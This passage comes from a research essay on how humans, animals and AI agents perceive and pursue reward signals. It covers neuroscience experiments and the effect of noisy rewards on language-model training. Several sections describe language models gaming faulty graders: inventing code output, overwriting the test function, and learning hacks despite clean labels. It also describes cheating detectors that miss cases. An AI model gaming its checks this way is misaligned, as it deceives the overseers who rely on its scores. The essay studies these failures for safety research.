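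In a separate test, people couldn't tell the masked symbols apart. They were right 48% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet by the end of training they chose correctly 63% of the time and won £7.50 on average, when random choices would have won nothing. They also preferred the winning symbols when they later saw them unmasked. Activity in the ventral striatum matched the values and prediction errors of a simple learning algorithm.

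Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this. *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2020) set out a plan to replicate the experiment. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) then reported evidence against unconscious learning in two versions of it. One was more sensitive, and the other hid the symbols differently and replaced money with a more basic reward.

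In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) report that several studies have failed to replicate the 2008 effect. They trained the same people with visible and hidden symbols and measured learning with d′, which is zero if people respond the same way to winning and losing symbols. It was 2.90 for visible symbols and 0.03 for hidden ones. People who had learned the visible symbols couldn't respond correctly once the researchers hid those symbols.

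Heart rate offers another way to detect learning, since the heart normally slows more after a mistake than after a success. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022) found this difference only when people had seen the symbol. So there was no sign that their bodies had learned something their choices didn't show. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) extends the conclusion to habits.

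*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) did find unconscious learning, but only when people were attending to the place where the symbol appeared.

The later studies used a stricter test, discarding any trial on which someone correctly judged the symbol's symmetry with even slight confidence. This might discard a few lucky guesses, but glimpsing part of a symbol can make a big difference. Pessiglione and colleagues had excluded two people who could describe parts of the symbols, and both had won unusually large amounts. On balance, people probably can't learn much from symbols they never see.

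But in all these experiments, the researchers hid the cue but let people see whether they had won. This is like covering the robot's view of the parcels but not its display. People may need to see a symbol to learn its value and still be unable to perceive the prediction error that drives the learning.

### How happy are you at this moment?

People who can't feel a single prediction error might still feel the combined effect of several. Rutledge and colleagues asked 26 people to make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, people rated how happy they were at that moment on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The best equation for predicting the ratings was

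Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR is the certain reward if the person took it, EV is the average payoff of the gamble if they gambled instead, and RPE is the difference between what the gamble paid and that average. The weights w set how much each of these matters. The forgetting factor γ makes older trials count for less.

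On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. Total earnings mattered surprisingly little. People started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not change significantly (60 at the start, 54 at the end).

An outcome of £0 can make people less happy or happier, depending on what they expected. In a gamble between £2 and £0, the expected value (EV) is £1, so an outcome of £0 gives a reward prediction error (RPE) of −£1. With weights w₂ on EV and w₃ on RPE, the two terms contribute w₂ − w₃ to happiness, which is negative because w₃ was larger than w₂. In a gamble between −£2 and £0, the signs are reversed, so the same £0 makes people happier.

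These results have held up well. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. An independent replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), mostly confirmed the original findings. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* added a term for gradual drift in mood. With that term, the equation explained 47% to 69% of the variation across four datasets.

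Even so, it would be hard to infer a reward signal from a happiness rating. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a reward from five trials ago had only 8% of the effect of a new one. But all the earlier trials together have about 61% of the total weight. A high rating might come from a small win just now, a large win a few trials ago or a promising gamble that hasn't paid out yet.

The ratings might not come from a reward signal. People could see every outcome and remember what they had hoped for, so they may have inferred how happy they ought to be.

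Brain scans don't settle this. Activity in the ventral striatum during the gambles predicted later happiness, but a test found no significant evidence that the gambles affected happiness through this activity. When people were asked to rate their happiness, it was related to activity in the right anterior insula, a region associated with awareness of the body and emotions, and no longer to activity in the striatum. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the striatum may matter more in tasks where people have something to learn.

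Drug studies provide better evidence of a link. Rutledge and colleagues cite a study in which boosting dopamine didn't change people's overall mood. But *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes a later experiment by Rutledge's group in which boosting dopamine amplified the effect of prediction errors on happiness. If the same wins and losses feel different when dopamine levels change, people can't be working out their happiness only from what they see on the screen.

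In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) asked 75 people to bet on races between two cars. The prize for each car was random and visible, so people only needed to learn how likely each car was to win. If someone gave a car an 80% chance of winning and it won, the error in that probability was 0.2, whatever the prize. Happiness followed this error more closely than the error in the expected prize. Mood therefore seems to track what people can learn from, so it would be a poor guide to their winnings.

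### Reporting the weights behind a choice

People may know more about the values they have learned than about the reward signal they learned them from. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave people 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. Afterwards, people reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the attribute weights that best explained their choices.

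The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range in earlier research, and a group of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Some people had an easy task because they used only one attribute. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

This alone doesn't show introspection, since people might have inferred their weights by remembering what they chose. So Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to estimate the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. This test separates introspection from inference, which the happiness ratings don't do.

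People could still have known things about themselves that the observers didn't, such as that they hate small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, partly because people with more experience of renting or choosing films were no more accurate. Accuracy varied widely, from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful did no better than others.

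The choices were artificial, with every attribute laid out in a table, so people may know less about their reasons in ordinary life. It is also possible to know a weight without knowing the reward that shaped it. The parcel robot might accurately report that it prefers express parcels without knowing that its counter once gave extra points for them.

### What pleasure might be

Steven Byrnes thinks people's access to reward is indirect because innate brain circuits produce a pleasure signal, which trains the learned values that motivate us. During a massage, the signal is strongly positive, so the brain learns to give a high value to what we are thinking about at the time. A week later, the idea of another massage is appealing because it resembles the experience of the first.

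The reward signal is also an input to the brain's world model, which learns to represent it as it does everything else. On this view, the pleasure we feel is the brain's model of the signal rather than the signal itself. People can also want to do something without liking it. For example, someone who is cold will climb the stairs to get a sweater because the learned value of the plan outweighs the discomfort.

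One reader objected that an innate circuit couldn't recognise an email from a close friend. Byrnes replied that the circuit receives input from dozens or hundreds of learned predictors, such as predictors of disgust and arousal. If so, the signal already depends on how the brain interprets events. Byrnes gave about a 30% chance that he would find the theory importantly wrong within a year or two.

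In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) argues instead that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of an experience, represents how good or bad something is for us. On this view, the pleasure of drinking when thirsty is about the water, and we can have it without being aware of any signal in the brain. Carruthers adds that valence needn't be conscious, which would fit the volunteers who worked for a dose of morphine they couldn't detect.

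Carruthers's main opponents are the philosophers Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward, who think pleasure is a command about the experience itself, roughly "more of me!" If valence is the basis of all our decisions, their view would mean that we always act to get certain experiences, which is close to saying everyone is a reward-seeker. If Carruthers is right, a parent who is glad that a child has recovered can want the recovery itself.

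Beliefs change what people feel. Carruthers cites findings that wine tastes better to people who expect it to be good, and that things hurt more when people expect pain. On Byrnes's theory, this could happen because expectations alter the brain's model of the reward signal, while on Carruthers's they alter its estimate of value. Either way, when people judge how rewarding something is by how it feels, their judgment partly reflects what they already believed.

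### Whether the blur is a safeguard

People's access to their reward signals therefore seems to be blurred, delayed and mixed with interpretation. Evolution may have favored this because it kept us from pursuing the signals themselves. That would fit with the parcel robot, which gave more of the credit to parcels when its reading of its reward was blurred.

But the blur could exist for other reasons. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* treats mood as the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes, which could be useful in itself. If every tree you visit has more fruit than you expected, the whole forest is probably coming into season, and you should expect more from the next tree. A running total of surprises is better for detecting such a trend than an exact reading of the latest one. *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the 'How' and 'Why' of Wellbeing* similarly explains well-being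 as a result of processes that detect errors and adapt behavior. Neither explanation depends on people being at risk of seeking the signal.

The blur might also have no function. There may never have been selection pressure for a precise connection between the learning signal and the parts of the brain that produce reports. Some of the blur may come from the experiments, in which people had to express everything they felt as a single number.

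To show that poor awareness of reward is a safeguard, researchers would need evidence that people or animals with clearer awareness are more likely to pursue the reward signal for its own sake, and that doing so made their ancestors less likely to survive or reproduce. None of these experiments tested that. Any protection that poor awareness does offer didn't stop four people from pressing a lever thousands of times for a dose of morphine they couldn't tell from a placebo.

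## What happens when animals and people can trigger or watch the signal

If an unclear view of reward protects people from pursuing it, a clearer view should make them pursue it more. No experiment has tested this directly, but researchers have let animals and a few patients press a button to stimulate the brain's reward system. They have also shown other people a live reading of activity in part of that system.

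### Rats with a pedal

James Olds and Peter Milner ran the first self-stimulation experiments at McGill University. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), they described rats that kept pressing a lever although it only sent a brief pulse of current into their brains. The main site was the septal area, near the middle of the brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats pressed about as often as they would have for a natural reward.

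Olds then mapped the effect across the brain, using 76 electrodes at roughly random sites (*Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, 1958). Rats sought stimulation at 36 of the sites, avoided it at 11 and were indifferent at the rest. They pressed a lever about 200 times an hour for stimulation at the front of the forebrain, often about 5,000 times at the back of the hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 times in one part of the midbrain.

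Olds placed the pedal under the only opening in the box, so rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour just by looking out. If the pedal did nothing, they soon lost interest and stepped on it five times an hour or less. But if the electrode was in a good spot, a single shock sent the rat searching round the box until it hit the pedal again. After two or three presses, it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second.

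This might have been a compulsion caused by being shut in a small box, so Olds also made rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on later days. They had received no stimulation yet that day, so they must have been running towards something they remembered. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. They put up with far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did for food.

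Popular accounts often merge these results. Macmillan's textbook caption *Olds and Milner experiment* places the electrodes in the hypothalamus and describes rats pressing thousands of times an hour, which fits Olds's later work better than the 1954 experiment on rats with septal electrodes. Another Macmillan caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, mentions 24 hours without rest and 5,000 presses an hour in the same sentence. In the 1958 review, the rat that pressed 5,000 times an hour had daily one-hour sessions. A rat with access to the pedal for two days pressed about 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again.

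Not all the rats were insatiable. Olds found that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as they physically could. But one rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours.

In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes neglected the food lever and starved, while rats with septal electrodes ate enough. Retellings of the starvation result usually leave out the one-hour limit.

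An electrode excites many types of cells near its tip, so these experiments can't show that dopamine was responsible. Researchers can now use light to activate only the dopamine neurons of genetically modified mice. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (Kim, Baratta and colleagues, 2012) found that imitating the burst of activity that follows an unexpected reward, which lasts about 200 milliseconds, was enough to reinforce an action. Mice will also press a lever for such stimulation, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* notes that some, but not all, keep pressing when it comes with a foot shock.

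The trigger can be less obvious than a lever. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, one of a mouse's own spontaneous movements set off the stimulation. At first the mouse did more of that movement, of similar movements and of whatever it had done a few seconds earlier. With repetition, it narrowed these down to the movement that triggered the stimulation. The mouse learned this without any reading of its dopamine, because it could act and then experience the result.

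### Patients with a button

Very few people have had a button of this kind. In the early 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave some of his patients a set of buttons connected to electrodes in different parts of their brains. A man with narcolepsy preferred the septal button. He said it made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he was frustrated that he never reached one. A man with epilepsy mostly pressed a button that made him irritable. He said it almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recall it.

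Neither account sounds like intense pleasure, and the second man seems to have wanted the stimulation without much liking it. A third patient, a gay man whose sexuality researchers tried to change in a notorious 1972 experiment, did report intense pleasure. He pressed more than 1,000 times in three hours and protested when the researchers disconnected him.

In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described the case most like reward tampering. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She repeatedly tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

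These were a few seriously ill people, so we can't tell how most people would react. Like the rats, they could trigger the signal and had felt the result, but they had no display of what their reward systems were doing.

### People with a reading

In the 2016 paper *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues tested whether people could learn to activate the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a tiny midbrain region with many dopamine neurons, if they could watch its activity through a brain scanner.

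*Temporal structure of learning to regulate ventral tegmental area* (Hakimi, MacInnes and colleagues, 2018) describes how the 19 people with true feedback tried to make themselves feel highly motivated for 20 seconds at a time, using memories, images or encouraging phrases. They did this five times without feedback, then 15 times with an on-screen thermometer that followed their VTA activity, then five more times without it. In other trials, for comparison, they counted backwards from 300 in fours. Other groups had no feedback, false feedback or feedback from the nucleus accumbens.

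Before training, people couldn't reliably activate the VTA by trying to motivate themselves. After training, those who had seen the true reading could activate it without the thermometer, but on average the other groups could not. The trend in the reading over the whole session accounted for about a third of the variation in people's improvement, though this estimate comes from a small sample of 19 people.

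In Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center*, one participant described trying to raise a thermometer bar that showed her VTA activity. Thinking "I can do this!" barely moved the bar, and imagining a $1,000,000 prize did little more. The bar rose sharply when she pictured herself running a race in front of a cheering crowd. MacInnes suggested to her that VTA activity might not have a clear feeling attached to it. If so, the thermometer showed people activity that they could not detect through introspection.

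There is no sign that the training made anyone crave more of it. MacInnes told KQED that the task was "very fatiguing for people", and Duke Today (2016) reported that the team had not tested whether the training changed behavior. The participants were following instructions, so the experiment measured their ability to do the task rather than their desire to do it. The scanner measured blood flow, which reflects dopamine only indirectly.

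Other studies cast doubt on how well the skill lasts. In *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain*, people could raise midbrain activity by imagining rewards before they had any feedback. True feedback improved their control, but inverted feedback did not. Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues (2022) combined data from two experiments, with 59 people in total, in *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*. The average improvement after the feedback ended was close to zero and didn't differ significantly between true and inverted feedback. Some people did keep the skill, and among those given true feedback, they tended to be the ones who had improved most during training (a correlation of 0.62).

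It may not matter much which part of the brain the reading comes from. In *Upregulation of reward mesolimbic activity and immune response to vaccination*, Lubianiker, Koren and Djerasi (2026) trained one group with feedback from reward areas and another with control feedback. Both groups increased activity in their reward systems. People who sustained high VTA activity tended to be imagining good things to come, which people can do without a scanner.

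A reading can also help people turn the signal down. Gu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults*, trained people at risk of gaming disorder to lower their VTA activity after they saw images from games. In a study that *Co-Boost* summarises, cocaine users who were better at activating the VTA with thoughts of other rewards craved cocaine less. We'd expect the opposite if control over the signal led to addiction, but heavy cocaine use might have weakened their control.

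### Mice that raised their own dopamine

Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*, tried something similar with mice. They implanted cells in part of the cortex that processes touch, and these cells glow differently when dopamine is present. Even when nothing was happening, dopamine there rose briefly about once every 140 seconds.

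The researchers then gave nine mice a drop of sugar water whenever their dopamine passed a threshold. The threshold rose after each success and slowly fell if the mouse made no progress. Nothing changed on the first day of training. On the second day, the background level of dopamine rose during the session by about one and a half times the height of an average spontaneous impulse. The impulses also became larger and more frequent. Before training, they started about 11 seconds after the mice began to lick the spout, but now they started about 5 seconds before the licking began.

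Three other mice received sugar at random times, and their dopamine didn't rise. When the researchers stopped giving sugar to the trained mice, the increase vanished the next day. It returned in the three mice that got the sugar back.

The mice in this study were working for sugar, although the university announced the result as *‘Feel Good’ Brain Messenger Can Be Willfully Controlled, New Study Reveals*, which could suggest that they were giving themselves pleasure. If more dopamine in that part of the cortex had been rewarding in itself, they could have kept increasing it without the sugar. The result may not apply to dopamine in the striatum, which is more closely linked to reinforcement. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* notes that when researchers stimulated dopamine there after particular movements, mice kept making those movements more often even after the stimulation ended.

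Foo and colleagues conclude that mice probably have an internal sense of their dopamine, since they had no other signal from the apparatus when they were succeeding. They may be right, but the mice could also have learned without such a sense. The sensor's reading went only to a computer. Sugar could have strengthened whatever state of mind or small movement happened to raise dopamine, just as the parcel robot learns to sort without seeing its score. The researchers measured only running and licking, so they could have missed such a movement.

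### People who turn the shortcut down

Most people know that some drugs produce intense pleasure, yet most never take heroin or cocaine. This shows that someone can know about a shortcut to reward, have some chance of taking it and still decide against it. The pleasure may still appeal to them, since cost, the law and fear of the consequences all contribute to the decision.

Some people who have already taken the shortcut try to block it. *Reward Function Design* describes alcoholics who take disulfiram and opioid addicts who take naltrexone as editing their own reward functions to agree with their values. Disulfiram adds a punishment by making people ill if they drink, while naltrexone removes the reward by blocking the receptors that heroin acts on.

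These patients have felt the result and often still crave it, yet their other desires can outweigh the craving for long enough to take a naltrexone pill. Many people later stop taking it. Doctors can instead give naltrexone as a monthly injection, so that the patient has to make the decision only 12 times a year.

Even people who try an addictive drug don't usually become addicted. In 1994, James Anthony and colleagues reported from a large US survey that about 17% of people who had tried cocaine had become dependent on it at some point, as had about 23% of those who had tried heroin.

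### Seeing, acting and having felt it

These cases differ in whether the subject could see a reading, could easily drive the signal and had already experienced a strong result:

| Subject | Sees a reading | Can easily drive the signal | Has experienced a strong result | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olds's rat before its first shock | No | Yes | No | Steps on the pedal by accident |
| The same rat afterwards | No | Yes | Yes | Presses hundreds or thousands of times an hour |
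| Volunteer in the scanner | Yes | No, it takes effort | No | Raises activity when asked |
| Person who has only read about cocaine | No | Often | No | Usually stays away |
| Person taking naltrexone | No | Not while the drug works | Yes | May crave opioids but blocks their effect |

The two rows about the rat are the most informative because they involve the same animal, pedal and electrode, and differ only in the rat's experience of stimulation. This fits Steven Byrnes's view that credit assignment responds much more to experienced reward than to descriptions of it. The ability to act matters too, since the rat couldn't have started pressing compulsively without a pedal.

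But experience isn't always necessary. The salt-craving rats went to the lever before it had ever brought them anything good, and a capable planner that already values reward could learn from a manual how to get it.

Compulsive self-stimulation clearly doesn't require a reading of the signal, because neither the rats nor Heath's patients had one. The scanner studies suggest that a reading isn't enough to cause it either, but they are weak evidence because the volunteers had to work hard for a change they might not have been able to feel, so they had little reason to get hooked.

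The thermometer did help some people find which thoughts worked. The parcel robot's display was useful in the same way when one of 1,000 switches raised the count. A reading might therefore make tampering more likely by helping an agent find its first big reward, even if the agent doesn't find the reading itself rewarding. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of animals the same well-hidden trigger and showing only one group a live signal of their dopamine. If the reading only helps with the search, that group should find the trigger sooner but press it no more often than the other group once both have found it.

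## Noisy, coarse and missing rewards in training

Showing an animal a live reading of its dopamine would change what it sees, but not the signal that trains it. With an artificial agent, engineers can also change the training signal. Changing that signal is different from blurring the agent's view of an accurate reward, which shifted credit from the reading to the parcel. If the parcel robot's counter makes mistakes, the software also trains the robot on them. The harm depends mostly on whether the robot can learn to cause those mistakes.

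### Errors that average out

Suppose the training software receives r + ε instead of the true reward r, where ε averages zero whatever the robot does. Leaving out the critic, the average update is proportional to

E[(r + ε) ∇log π(a|s)] = E[r ∇log π(a|s)] + E[ε ∇log π(a|s)]

For any particular action, ∇log π is fixed and ε averages to zero, so the last term also averages to zero. The noise doesn't change the average update, but it adds σ²E[‖∇log π‖²] to the update's variance, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

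Suppose one parameter sets the odds that the robot sorts or drives to the counter, and the odds are even. Sorting earns 1 and driving earns 0. The gradient term is +0.5 for sorting and −0.5 for driving, so the average update is 0.25. If the counter adds or subtracts 2 points at random, the average is still 0.25, but the variance rises from 0.0625 to 1.0625. The robot then needs 17 times as many parcels to get an equally reliable average.

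A pass/fail reward can only be wrong by flipping. If the counter flips each reward with probability e, the average reward it reports is

E[r′|r] = (1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e)r

The constant e doesn't affect the average update. Action probabilities add up to 1, so ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's actions, and a bonus that every action receives cancels out. The average update is therefore the original gradient multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is 60% of its original size when e = 0.2.

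The ranking of policies also stays the same as long as e is below 0.5. At e = 0.2, a policy that sorts 90% of parcels correctly scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and one that sorts 50% correctly scores 0.5. At e = 0.5 every policy scores the same, and above that the worst policy scores best.

Graders often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the general multiplier as

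J = 1 − (share of wrong answers that pass) − (share of correct answers that fail)

### What normalising changes

Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program converts each answer's reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

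*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that with random errors, the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the grader reports. The errors change σ as well. If the model gets half its answers right and e = 0.2, the gap falls from 2 to 1.2, which is the 60% we'd expect. If it gets a tenth right, the gap falls from 3.33 to 1.37, or 41% of its original size. Random errors therefore shrink the gap by a larger fraction on questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly.

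Normalising can also magnify a single grading mistake. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the grader fails them all, their rewards are identical and the group doesn't change the model. If the grader passes one by accident, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. These effects cancel out over many groups, but they make training more erratic.

*Rate or Fate?* predicts that if J is above zero, noise slows learning but doesn't change the model's final accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that this fails if training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as training often does. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy, which further training doesn't raise.

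Most experiments show that models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report a 2025 experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, when the rewards for 40% of questions were wrong, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were accurate. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were wrong, although J (the share of correct answers rewarded minus the share of incorrect answers rewarded) was still 0.4.

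Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs. When they flipped the rewards of whole groups, the score stayed within 1 point of the original 89.0 at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. It fell substantially at 40%. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so at error rate e the average update is 1 − 2e times the accurate one. Flipping the rewards of individual answers lowered the score more. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 86.4, compared with 89.1 for whole groups. These were small tests, with 90 problems and only a few runs per setting.

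### Correcting for known error rates

If engineers know how often the grader is wrong, they can remove the bias its errors add to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) adapts a method for learning from mislabelled data. When a pass/fail reward flips 20% of the time, the paper's formula replaces each reported 1 with 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and each reported 0 with −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. A true 1 then averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and a true 0 averages zero.

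The corrected rewards vary more, so the experience the agent needs may grow by a factor of up to a constant times 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 in this example before multiplying by the constant. The method still raised average scores on five Atari games by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at 30%. El Mansouri and colleagues later adapted the idea to GRPO and gained up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics with real reward models.

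These corrections assume that the grader's errors don't depend on how the agent answers. Gupta and Joshi note that one such correction failed when the errors in the answer key were the model's own typical mistakes. They found no tests of these corrections against errors that a model could exploit.

### When a coin toss improves the score

A reward that depends on a coin toss has J = 0, so the average update should be zero. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards.

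*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of an answer. The derivation above leaves out clipping. The paper argues that clipping biases the update towards behavior that was already likely, so training can strengthen good habits from the model's earlier training even though the rewards contain no information.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model improved because it had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems, only accurate rewards gave steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that stronger models outside the Qwen family can also improve.

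A newer experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), used meaningless questions too. Researchers gave an early version of OLMo-2 an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random text, and rewarded its answers at random. In the best of 32 runs, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%.

Nobody has settled which explanation is right, but a rising score doesn't prove that the model learned from its reward. Random rewards might also strengthen bad habits, so a model that already tended to cheat could cheat more.

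### Errors that the agent can learn to cause

Now suppose the error depends on what the agent does. If the reported reward is r + b(s,a), the average update is

E[r ∇log π(a|s)] + E[b(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)]

The last term no longer disappears, because it pushes the policy towards whatever makes the error largest. Training increases the true reward and the error together, and where they conflict, the larger one can determine what the policy learns.

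A counter might add an undeserved point on 1% of the robot's moves, chosen at random. Another counter might add one whenever the robot bumps the belt, which it does on 1% of its moves. Both counters have the same error rate at first, but bumping the belt earns a point every time, so training can make the robot do it constantly.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference by training two models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model then answered correctly:

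| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of all correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

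When the grader wrongly failed one format, the models learned to avoid it. Wrong passes were much worse if the models could learn to get them. When "Certainly" triggered a wrong pass, the models added the word to mostly sound reasoning, but once every answer passed they had little left to learn. When "python" triggered one, they wrote code and made up its output instead of doing the sum.

The reward's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results. The damage also depended on whether the model could discover how to exploit the fault. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault triggered by that word did it no harm.

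Ordinary graders have similar weaknesses. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs ended up being just "Thought Process:" because its grader tended to pass answers with such openings. Plesner and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether programs would pass their tests. The scores it gave kept rising while the true score fell from 70.4 to 65.2.

### Which noise could discourage tampering

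All the tricks in the table leave the grader intact, so they are reward hacking. Tampering with the grader would enter the update the same way, as a reward that depends on the agent's action. If the parcel robot rigs its counter, the error b(s,a) could be very large.

Random flips don't remove the advantage of tampering. Suppose the robot sorts 80% of parcels correctly, while a rigged counter gives it full marks. If each mark then has a 20% chance of being flipped before it reaches the training software, the average reward for sorting falls from 0.8 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the average reward for rigging falls from 1 to 0.8.

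Noise discourages tampering only if it makes tampering unreliable. For example, an inspector could ignore the counter and count the bins by hand on a randomly chosen half of all days. Rigging the counter would then earn only 0.5 on average, while sorting would still earn 0.8.

Egashira and colleagues ran a version of this test by making the "python" trick work only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen began to learn the trick and then recovered after about 100 steps. When it worked only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally, probably because they could learn to answer most of the sums correctly, which earned more reward.

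The method depends on honest work earning a high reward. If the robot could sort only 30% of parcels correctly, rigging would still earn more, at 0.5. Gupta and Joshi report that models learn to overwrite their graders most readily when honest reward is scarce. Ordinary noise might therefore make tampering more likely on hard tasks, because it slows the learning that would let honest work earn more.

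Inspections also don't necessarily remove the habit. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with an accurate one every tenth step, models that would have stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse required the accurate grader every second step. Even then, most models kept using the trick alongside correct answers, because it carried no penalty.

### Noise in the detector

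*Steering RL Training* measured cheating directly in Qwen3 4B, which was trained on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that tested its code. The paper calls this reward hacking, but it is tampering in the sense used here. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the loophole. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers passed only because it had replaced the function. In another 14%, it replaced the function even though its code was correct.

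The researchers then penalised answers that a detector identified as cheating. The cheating rate stayed at about 0% with a perfect detector, but averaged 15% with one that was right 90% of the time, because one run learned to cheat.

In that run, the detector missed a few cheating answers around step 50, and the average reward for cheating rose sharply. The derivations above describe averages over many updates, but a single run can differ from those averages by chance. If a few undetected cheats make the model cheat more often, the detector has more chances to miss one.

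The kind of mistake a detector made mattered more than its overall accuracy. A detector that read the model's internal activity was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet it prevented cheating completely when used to apply penalties. A language model used as a judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85–95% of the cheating and gave some protection. It penalised many honest answers, so the model being trained learned less about programming. There were only a few runs of each kind, and in most of them the model either learned to cheat on a large scale or hardly cheated at all.

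### A clean reward can still teach hacking

Removing errors from the reward may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini only on honest solutions, and it still learned to hack. They gave it programming problems in which one test was wrong, so it could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one.

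Researchers first told a model to pass tests even if this required special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

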